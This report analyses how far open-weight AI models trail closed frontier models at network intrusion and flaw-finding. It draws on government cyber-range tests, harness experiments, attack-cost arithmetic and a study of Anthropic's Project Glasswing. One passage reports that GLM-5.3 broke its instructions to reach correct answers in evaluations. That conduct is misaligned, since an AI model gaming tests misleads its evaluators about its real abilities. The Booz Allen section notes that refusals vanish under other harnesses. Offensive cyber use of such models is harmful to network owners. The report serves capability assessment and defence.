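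Moonshot's measures evidently did not keep the model from attacking networks. One possible reason is that they were aimed at writing exploits, while an intruder already inside a network can often get further with stolen passwords and badly configured services, which require no new exploit. Another is that AISI tested the version Moonshot sells through its API, which may differ from the weights people can download. AISI has not published an ExploitBench score for the model, so it is unclear how much exploit-writing ability it lost. A state with the weights could also try to restore the missing skill by training the model on its own hacking data.

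### Zero Energy

A week before the Kimi K3.1 Pro results, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) showed how much the best closed models had improved since June. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route that its designers had planted for the attacker to find.

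*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate account systems for a company's offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software monitors individual computers. The models started from a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research department's Windows computers and gave them no further guidance.

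GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its fastest was 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 runs with a median of 42.6 hours. A fault in the test equipment stopped a twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These samples are small too, but the result is much clearer than the earlier ones because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

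The models reached their goal partly by doing research. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The need for this research is probably why the older model made no progress. When a network has no planted route, a model can't succeed just by recognising a familiar weakness and applying a familiar method.

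The most serious of the many reservations in AISI's technical report is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services directly. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, so the test does not show that they could have done so. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, though, the mistake can't explain why it failed where the Astra models succeeded.

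AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work properly on the simulated machines. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The whole network ran on the company's own premises, without the cloud services that most organisations now use. The lack of cloud services may matter less for national security, since some sensitive government networks stay off the public cloud.

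Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already measured a large difference between the same two generations. In part of its test, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy problems, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any problem in the top grade. Sol's nearly identical scores on the three lower grades suggest that those grades don't separate problems very well by difficulty.

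No published result shows an open-weight model succeeding on Zero Energy. AISI says that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest range, which is presumably Zero Energy. General ability is a poor guide to which model is better at attacking networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weaker attacker than GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it the higher score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming jobs, at 65.7% to 58.2%.

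### Why the estimates differ

The measured lags, from the release of the closed model to that of the open-weight one, are as follows:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 single tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 70 single tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
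| CAISI, overall cyber rating | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

Part of the spread comes from which skill is tested. For example, Kimi K3's overall cyber rating in the joint test rests on ExploitBench alone, while CAISI rated other models on more tasks in several areas. Kimi K3's rating therefore has a wider margin of error, and it would be too low if the model were unusually bad at browser exploits.

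Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models approach full marks. Epoch AI found that this had hidden much of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which became visible only on newer and harder tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, up from 78.5% for the model before it, according to Alex Goryachev. An open-weight model that scored 100% next spring would match Astra on that test even if Astra were much better at attacking harder targets. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring several years of progress with a single set of benchmarks.

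Token limits can put open-weight models at a disadvantage. A model that needs a lot of text to reason may use up 100 million tokens while it is still making progress. The limit seems not to have mattered on the 70 single tasks. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with twenty times as many tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. AISI has not reported a similar check for The Last Ones.

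AISI also made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The underestimate could be larger than AISI thinks. When the consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by the threat they pose, adding software around the models erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

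Some scores may instead be too high because the model cheated. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks in tests by Irregular but broke its instructions to get correct answers in others. An evaluator who misses this will credit the model with a skill it did not use. The broken rules wouldn't matter to a real attacker, but the shortcut may not exist on a real target.

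How a test treats safeguards makes the biggest practical difference. In the government tests, AISI and CAISI used closed models with the developers' misuse filters disabled, to measure the most the models could do. An American or British agency might get such a version from the developer. Other governments would mostly have to use the public version, which blocks many attacks, or find a way round its filters. The best model they can use for an attack may therefore be an open-weight one, even when it is six months behind. The published lags describe the advantage of a state with privileged access and overstate what an ordinary customer would gain from a closed model.

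### Networks without defenders

None of AISI's published comparisons had people defending the network, and The Last Ones has no defensive software either. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI investigated its alerts. A real security team could disconnect a machine or change passwords after the first suspicious sign, which might waste hours of the attacker's work.

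*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, reports experiments in which AI attackers faced an automated defender that closed connections and changed rules during the attack. The attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, and in several military-style networks the defender stopped every attack. Alias Robotics sells defensive products, so it has an interest in the result. The wide range of success rates suggests that a network's layout matters as much as whether it has a defender.

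Active defence could make the most capable models either more or less valuable than the range results suggest. If defenders shut an intruder out after one clumsy move, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row would be far more valuable than Kimi K3.1 Pro's three in ten. But if fast automated defence stops even the best models, as in some of Alias Robotics' networks, the more capable model has no advantage. AISI's results can't show which case is more common, because a model that is easy to detect on a range scores the same as one that stays hidden.

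The ranges also don't test most of what an intelligence service does once it has access to a network. On Zero Energy, the models had to gain control of one set of computers. They did not have to stay there unnoticed for months, work out which documents were worth taking, or damage equipment at a chosen moment. A model that is better at breaking in may not be better at these tasks.

### What only closed models could do

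In April 2026, only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts in July, and by the end of that month anyone could download the model. So this ability stayed out of public reach for less than four months. In July, still only closed models could complete the attack reliably or turn browser flaws into exploits that gave full control.

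By December, an open-weight model could sometimes break into networks with basic protection. Among the models with published results, only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-protected network with no planted weakness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

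Open-weight models are therefore already enough for a state that wants to get into neglected networks, at least if it can tolerate failed attempts. For hardened networks, it needs frontier models for now. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, then between January and April 2027 an open-weight model should be able to match Astra's result on Zero Energy. This projection rests on a handful of cases, and AISI cautioned in July that earlier lags don't predict how quickly open-weight models will follow a sudden improvement in frontier models.

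## Whether tools, repetition and cheap computing make up for a weaker model

An attacker can put more engineering than an evaluator does into a model's harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. Some security companies and researchers say the harness matters more than the model. If so, a state with good engineers and plenty of computing power could get frontier results from an older open-weight model, and a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks would matter much less.

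### How much a harness adds

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws of different kinds in it, and had the model search for them with and without help. The full system combined the model with rules that spot suspicious code patterns and with test inputs the researchers had written by hand. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes. Without those additions, the model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and could not produce an input that triggered any of the flaws.

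Most of that difference comes from conventional software. The pattern rules and hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another component had already found the only one credited to the model. The system would apparently have found all nine without the model, so the experiment is little evidence that a harness makes a weak model strong, though it is good evidence that an evaluator can credit a model with results that came from its harness.

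Riegler and colleagues accept that results from a single planted target don't generalise, since they revised their system through five versions against the same nine flaws. They also address the objection that building a good harness takes expertise, so withholding the best models still stops most attackers. They answer that the restrictions are aimed at state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once it is public. They agree that restrictions cause delay, though more for particular exploits than for a general level of ability. They don't claim that systems matter more than models, because they never varied the size of the model.

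AgentFlow, a project that Riegler and colleagues cite, gives a better idea of how much a harness can help a capable model. The same model solved between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness. The odds of success with the best harness were therefore 16 times those with the worst, a difference of about 480 points on CAISI's scale. That is slightly more than the gap CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

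But 480 points is the difference between the worst harness and the best, and a competent agency would not start from the worst. The owner of a frontier model can build a good harness too. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266, using about four times as many tokens. A harness closes the gap between two models only if the side with the weaker model has the better harness, or if the stronger model is already close to the best possible result on the task.

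Commercial tests produced similar results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting one common kind of access-control flaw. Two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% and 28%, and a purpose-built system from the security company Semgrep scored 53% to 61%. In a test by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's harness solved 35. Semgrep and Graphistry sell the systems that scored highest.

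### Small models and the flaws Mythos Preview found

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described old flaws the model had found in widely used software. Within days, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested much smaller models, most of them open-weight, on two of those flaws. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder because it depends on how the code compares very large numbers. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it.

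The main criticism was that Fort had shown the models where to look. Fort gave them only the faulty piece of code and some background, and for OpenBSD the prompt also named the behaviour that caused the problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that many people cited the result as if it showed that a cheap model could find such flaws in a large program unaided, which Fort had not claimed. Fort called the scores an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search, and did not ask them to build working exploits.

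False alarms were another problem. When a reader suggested testing the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six of the models on it three times each. Three of them, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, reported a flaw every time. If a model reports a flaw whether or not there is one, its perfect detection rate is worthless unless something else checks its answers. Semgrep's *Mythos* says that finding a known flaw after the fact means little without the rate of false alarms and some evidence that the method works on other flaws.

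Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder version of the test, in which Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked each one eight times to find the flaw. None found either flaw, according to the penetration tester's essay. Eight failures are weak evidence about any one model, since a model with a 10% chance of success per run would fail all eight runs 43% of the time. But if all five models had that chance, all forty runs would fail less than 2% of the time.

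The five included closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that, in a different set-up, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one. Semgrep's result was therefore probably due in part to its plain prompt. Even in Vidoc's set-up, the two models only partly reproduced two other Mythos findings.

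### Searching everything

Fort answered the criticism by building a scanner that does not have to be told where the flaw is. *System Over Model* describes how the scanner sends every file to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. In three runs on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw every time, gpt-oss-20b twice and Qwen3-32B once. The review stages also removed most of the false alarms on the repaired code.

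Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with one of OpenAI's cheapest closed models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort checked the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants, and several were real. FreeBSD's developers confirmed some of them and were still investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old. Together, this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models cost less than $100. At Vidoc's price of up to $30 a file, scanning FreeBSD alone could cost about a million dollars.

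The cheaper approach requires a lot of checking. Suppose ten of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a scanner catches two-thirds of those but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other files. It will report about seven real flaws and 350 false ones. A defender has to check the whole list or risk leaving a serious flaw unfixed, while an attacker can stop at the first usable flaw and so spends less time on false alarms.

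In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar repeated the scan on about fifty FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models small enough for a consumer graphics card. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first. Google's Gemma 4 31B had reported a safety check that the code did not contain. But it found the flaw in all 17 later runs, and gpt-oss-20b's own review upheld the finding in 11 of 14. Repetition did not eliminate the false alarms. Only one of the 30 findings in Gemma's first run was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. An added step, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, cut the 30 findings to five. The whole project cost about $12.

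Someone who can run the software can filter reports better by trying to trigger each flaw. Niels Provos, who in 1998 added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw, built a harness that does this. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Provos reports using it with Claude models and then with Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.1, changing only the model. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and produced a test that confirmed it, without help. This is stronger evidence than the FreeBSD repeats because nobody had reported the flaw before.

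The same project also showed the limits of a harness, because a smaller version of the Qwen model could not run the workflow at all. Provos switched to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the deep analysis needed to work out how serious the new flaw was. Provos concludes that model quality "sets the floor" for what a harness can achieve, and that open-weight models are now good enough for finding flaws.

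AISLE also reports that its commercial system found six flaws in curl, a very common program for transferring data, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reported none. But Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) notes that AISLE combines closed models with open ones that it has trained further. The curl result therefore supports the claim that the system built around a model matters, but does not show that open-weight models are enough.

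### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Those experiments are mostly about finding flaws. The boldest claim about carrying out a whole attack comes from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which says Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Claude Mythos when given a harness. The report introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which averages a score for finding flaws in software without its source code and a score for how far a model gets in breaking into a defended company network. Among the 18 models tested without a harness, Mythos came first with 80, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 38 and 37, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13.

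Booz Allen gives no score for this result. Without a harness, Sonnet 5 scored 27 for attacking the network and zero for finding flaws, and it is unclear whether the harness improved both. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, since Booz Allen notes that a model that refuses an attack in one set-up may carry it out in another. Booz Allen also did not test open-weight or Chinese models with optimised harnesses, although it thinks such a combination could probably complete a whole attack. It is therefore unknown how the 18 models would rank if each had a good harness.

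The firm also has a commercial interest in the threat. It sells cyber services to the US government, and The Next Web reports that the firm launched the index together with a product for disrupting AI attackers.

The search for flaws separated the models more clearly. American and Chinese models both scored close to the maximum on a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program. The report says that nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library, but also that only Anthropic's best models spotted it and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The report does not reconcile these statements, but either way, a planted flaw that many models can find is a poor test of whether they can find a real one.

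Booz Allen (2026) published an updated index of 30 models on 28 October. The best Chinese score for attacking the network had risen from 47 to 70, achieved by GLM-5.3-Flash, which users can run on their own computers. The best American score was still 86, so the gap had shrunk from 39 points to 16 in under two months. American models kept a clear lead in finding flaws.

### The price of another attempt

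Cheap models allow more attempts for the same money. In July, AISI published what its comparisons of open and closed models cost at the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | One range run of 100 million tokens | One task that both models always solve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | About $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

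For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro but not quite two with GLM-5.2. If Opus had a 10% chance of taking over a network in one run, GLM-5.2 would need a chance of about 5.5% per run to do as well for the same money, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 0.15%.

Weaker models often use more tokens, which can offset their lower price per token. In Provos's harness, one investigation took about 10 million tokens with a Claude model and 27 million on average with GLM 5.1. As a result, GLM 5.1 cost about as much per investigation as Claude Sonnet, roughly $30, though still much less than Claude Opus, which cost $150.

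Cost differences like these matter to someone with many targets. One run against each of 100,000 networks would cost $8.5 million with Opus and $119,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An intelligence service with one important target is unlikely to pick a worse model to save $84. It might still use the cheaper model because it can run that model privately or because the closed model refuses the job.

A state can also spend heavily to get more out of an open model. AgentFlow searched for a better harness on 192 graphics processors for seven days, and its open-weight model found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, two of them critical. The search used about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

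### Repetition and detection

Suppose a weaker model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a network and a stronger one in 70%. If failures do no harm and each attempt is independent, the weaker model needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, while the stronger one needs three.

The sums change if a failure can give the attacker away. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, because the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p and ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker is back at the start and can try again. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of eventual success is

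p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For the two models, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Weaker model (10% per attempt) | Stronger model (70% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 99% |
| 20% | 36% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

Repeated attempts make up for most of the difference between the models when hardly anyone is watching the network, but for little of it when the defender is alert. The odds of eventual success are the odds of success in one attempt divided by the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign. The stronger model's odds in one attempt are 21 times as high, so the weaker model can match it only if its failures are 1/21 as likely to end the campaign. For example, if each of the stronger model's failures has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, the chance for the weaker model's failures would have to be about 1%.

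Being caught also matters less to an attacker with many suitable targets. A criminal group that tries to extort a thousand similar companies would break into about 360 of them at the 36% rate, and could give up on the rest. A state that wants the files of one ministry would have a 64% chance of failing and alerting the defender.

### Models that never succeed

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero for a target, repeated attempts don't help. A model with a 10% success rate across many targets could still have no chance on a particular one, because it might succeed every time on a tenth of them and never on the others, rather than one time in ten on each.

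Some failures are bad luck and can be fixed by running the model again, but others persist. Gemma missed the FreeBSD flaw by chance and found it on a second run. By contrast, Fort's scanner missed some known flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL with every model tried, including GPT-5.4, and Fort expects it to miss many of the complex logical flaws that AISLE's full system has found. Kimi K3's failure to complete any browser exploits in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI may also be of the persistent kind.

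Using several different models can make up for a blind spot in one of them. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested open-weight models on ten practice targets. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 on its own, but it approached the targets differently, so the two together could do more than GLM 5.1 alone. An attacker with 29 attempts may therefore do better by splitting them between two models than by using them all on the stronger one.

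Newer open models may also make better use of extra time than their predecessors did. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told Johnson in August that cheap models can now outperform the big frontier models on some tasks if they are given longer to work. Half a year earlier, he said, an open model on a long, complex task "would just get lost".

A state planning an attack can search its own copy of the target's software for flaws and test exploits on it as often as it likes without alerting anyone. But finding difficult flaws and writing full exploits are also the tasks that weaker models are most likely to be unable to do, however many times they try. Open-weight models do better at moving through a network once they are inside, but each failure there risks discovery.

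Even in the laboratory, an agency may not know whether its model has a small chance of success or none. If the model fails 29 times in a row, a 10% chance of success per attempt looks unlikely, but a model with a 1% chance would fail that many times in a row about three times out of four. The agency would need about 300 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing such a model succeed at least once.

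## Cyber defence when some firms had a frontier model and others did not

A software company can use AI to search its own code for flaws and, unlike an attacker, can repair what it finds. The best evidence on how much a better model helps comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it did not sell to the public, to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Chinese and Russian firms could not join. This created a natural experiment in which some companies had a frontier model and others had only weaker ones.

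### Who had the model

The twelve launch partners were all American: Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers Broadcom, NVIDIA and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Many had already used the model for several weeks. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name.

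Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms had barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all of its models. These companies could still use Chinese models. The best of those in June was GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, according to CAISI. Z.ai published the weights of the stronger GLM-5.3 only at the end of August, although Axios reports that selected security partners had access earlier. For most of the six months after the launch, Chinese firms were therefore in the position of a government that relies on open-weight models while its rival has a frontier model.

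### How the study works

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the two groups using the public record of software flaws. Disclosed flaws normally get a number in the CVE list, an international catalogue that also records the date, the affected product and often the finder's name. Mosk collected the 176,384 flaws published there between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 that appeared only in China's national database. Each flaw counts towards the company whose product contains it, so a flaw that Google's researchers find in Windows counts towards Microsoft.

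The main comparison covers 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose a firm goes from 20 disclosed flaws a month to 60 after getting the model, while a firm without it goes from 5 to 10. The first firm's disclosures tripled and the second's doubled, so the estimated effect of the model is a factor of 1.5. Mosk's equation is

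log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect covers lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect covers anything that changed disclosures at all firms. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from April onwards (May for IBM) and 0 otherwise. Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is 2.19, firms with access disclosed 119% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend.

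The 119% measures the effect of access only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant difference between their trends in the months before access. When Mosk treated the programme as if it had started a year earlier, the estimated effect was minus 3%. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms gives an effect between 100% and 139%. But 13 firms is a small sample, and a test that relies only on the differences among them gives a 95% interval from about 40% to 240%.

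Chinese disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the rules limit what anyone can share abroad. If officials had begun to hold back more flaws after April 2026, Chinese firms would have seemed to fall behind for reasons unrelated to AI. But Chinese vendors themselves published 62 flaws a month after the launch, up from 46 before. Mosk accepts that flaws officials kept out of every database can't be detected in public data.

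### More flaws, including serious ones

Compared with Chinese firms, a Glasswing firm disclosed more flaws of every type that Mosk examined:

| Type of flaw | Per firm and month before launch | Estimated increase | Extra flaws per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 119% | 36 |
| High-impact (potential damage above the median) | 14 | 151% | 23 |
| Attackers can use it remotely without a login | 5 | 111% | 7 |
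| No automatic test can confirm it | 16 | 105% | 17 |

The last type includes missing permission checks and weak cryptography, and finding these requires understanding how the software is supposed to behave. The extra flaws therefore went beyond memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they make a program crash.

The 119% is an average that gives CrowdStrike, which had almost no flaws, as much weight as Microsoft. The total number of flaws grew faster. The average Glasswing firm's monthly count rose from 29 to 116, mainly because the combined count for Google and Microsoft rose from about 170 to more than 1,200. Giving large firms more weight raises the estimated effect of access to about 210%.

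The firms' own security teams, which had Mythos Preview, found 32 flaws a month per firm, up from four. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing firms, but reports from independent individuals, who had no access to the model, also roughly tripled. Public models probably helped them find many flaws.

Most of the extra outside reports came from newcomers, while researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' products tended to move elsewhere. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other firms outside China. Companies without the model therefore got some of the benefit. The shift was small, about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical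 specialist, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025.

### How much of the gain needed Mythos Preview

The 119% may include the benefit of Anthropic's public models, because Chinese firms could not use those either. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. When Mosk estimates the two effects separately, disclosures rise by 57% from the release of Opus 4.6 and by a further 63% with access to Mythos Preview. In the version that gives large firms more weight, nearly all of the increase comes with Mythos Preview. The split is rough because the two events were only two months apart and many partners were already using Mythos Preview in the second month.

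A state that waited four months for GLM-5.2 could in principle have had the first part of this gain without access to any closed model. However, Chinese firms' disclosures did not jump when GLM-5.2 came out. Huawei published 16 flaws a month in April and May and 12 a month from June to September. Three months may have been too short for the firms to put the model to use, or they may have found flaws they did not publish. A company may also need skilled staff and a good harness as well as a model.

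Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel, which could buy Anthropic's public models, and finds an effect of 40%. This comparison is better evidence about Mythos Preview itself, but it covers only April and May, when the difference between the Glasswing firms and Chinese firms was also still small. It may also understate the effect, because some of the 26 could have been among the more than forty unnamed organisations that Anthropic gave the model to at the launch. Oracle disclosed 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September, but Mosk's data do not show which models Oracle was using.

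### What attackers did

Finding more flaws improves security only if attackers would otherwise have used them. Before the launch, 1.2% of the Glasswing firms' flaws were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already using them when they became public. Mosk found that this share fell after the launch by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the 26 large firms outside China.

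But the number of zero-days did not change significantly. Suppose the 13 firms disclose 380 flaws a month and attackers are already using four of them. If the firms then disclose 830 and attackers are still using four, the share of zero-days falls from 1.1% to 0.5%. Mosk concludes that such dilution explains the result. AI led the firms to disclose many more flaws that attackers were not using, but there is no evidence yet that it deprived attackers of flaws they would have used.

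Such an effect could still exist. The count of zero-days after the launch covers only two months, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 80%. Attackers had also developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before Glasswing began, so any benefit should appear later.

Publishing more flaws did not noticeably help attackers either. Relative to the 26 firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws for which researchers released exploit code stayed about the same, so the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. There is no sign that attacks also rose. Attackers probably have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws, so they may ignore most of a sudden increase in published flaws.

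### The repair bottleneck

Mosk finds that vendors repaired flaws as quickly after the launch as before it. The data come from the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that records when it reports a flaw and when the vendor fixes it. Before the launch, Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

This measure leaves out flaws that have not yet been fixed. Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and at that rate it would take 21 months to disclose 10,000. The actual increase in the firms' monthly disclosures was more than twice as large, and at that rate it would take about nine months.

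The backlog is easier to see in open-source software, where Anthropic searches for flaws itself and reports them to the people who maintain each program. By 2 November, it had entered 7,349 findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 193 had not yet reached a maintainer, and the rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

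The figure of 217 is probably too low. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 repairs on its dashboard, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so VulnCheck is wrong to treat the rise as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first.

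Even Anthropic's figures show reports arriving much faster than repairs. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, it had reported 5,087 flaws, of which maintainers had repaired 629. The number without a known repair had tripled to about 4,460. At the maintainers' pace of about 100 repairs a month, fixing the remaining flaws would take nearly four years.

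Some of those reports will never require a fix. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 others without this check. Poireault reports that the maintainer of curl, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Checking is slow at Anthropic too. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

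The ledger and Mosk's results describe different software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source projects and excludes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Large companies can assign paid engineers to handle large numbers of reports, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. A better model is therefore more useful to an organisation that has people to act on what the model finds.

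### How long the head start lasts

Glasswing gave defenders only a temporary head start, because anyone with a capable enough model can find flaws that have not yet been fixed. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. In one set of tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). On Epoch AI's lower estimate of GLM-5.3's ability, attackers without access to closed models were still somewhat behind at that point.

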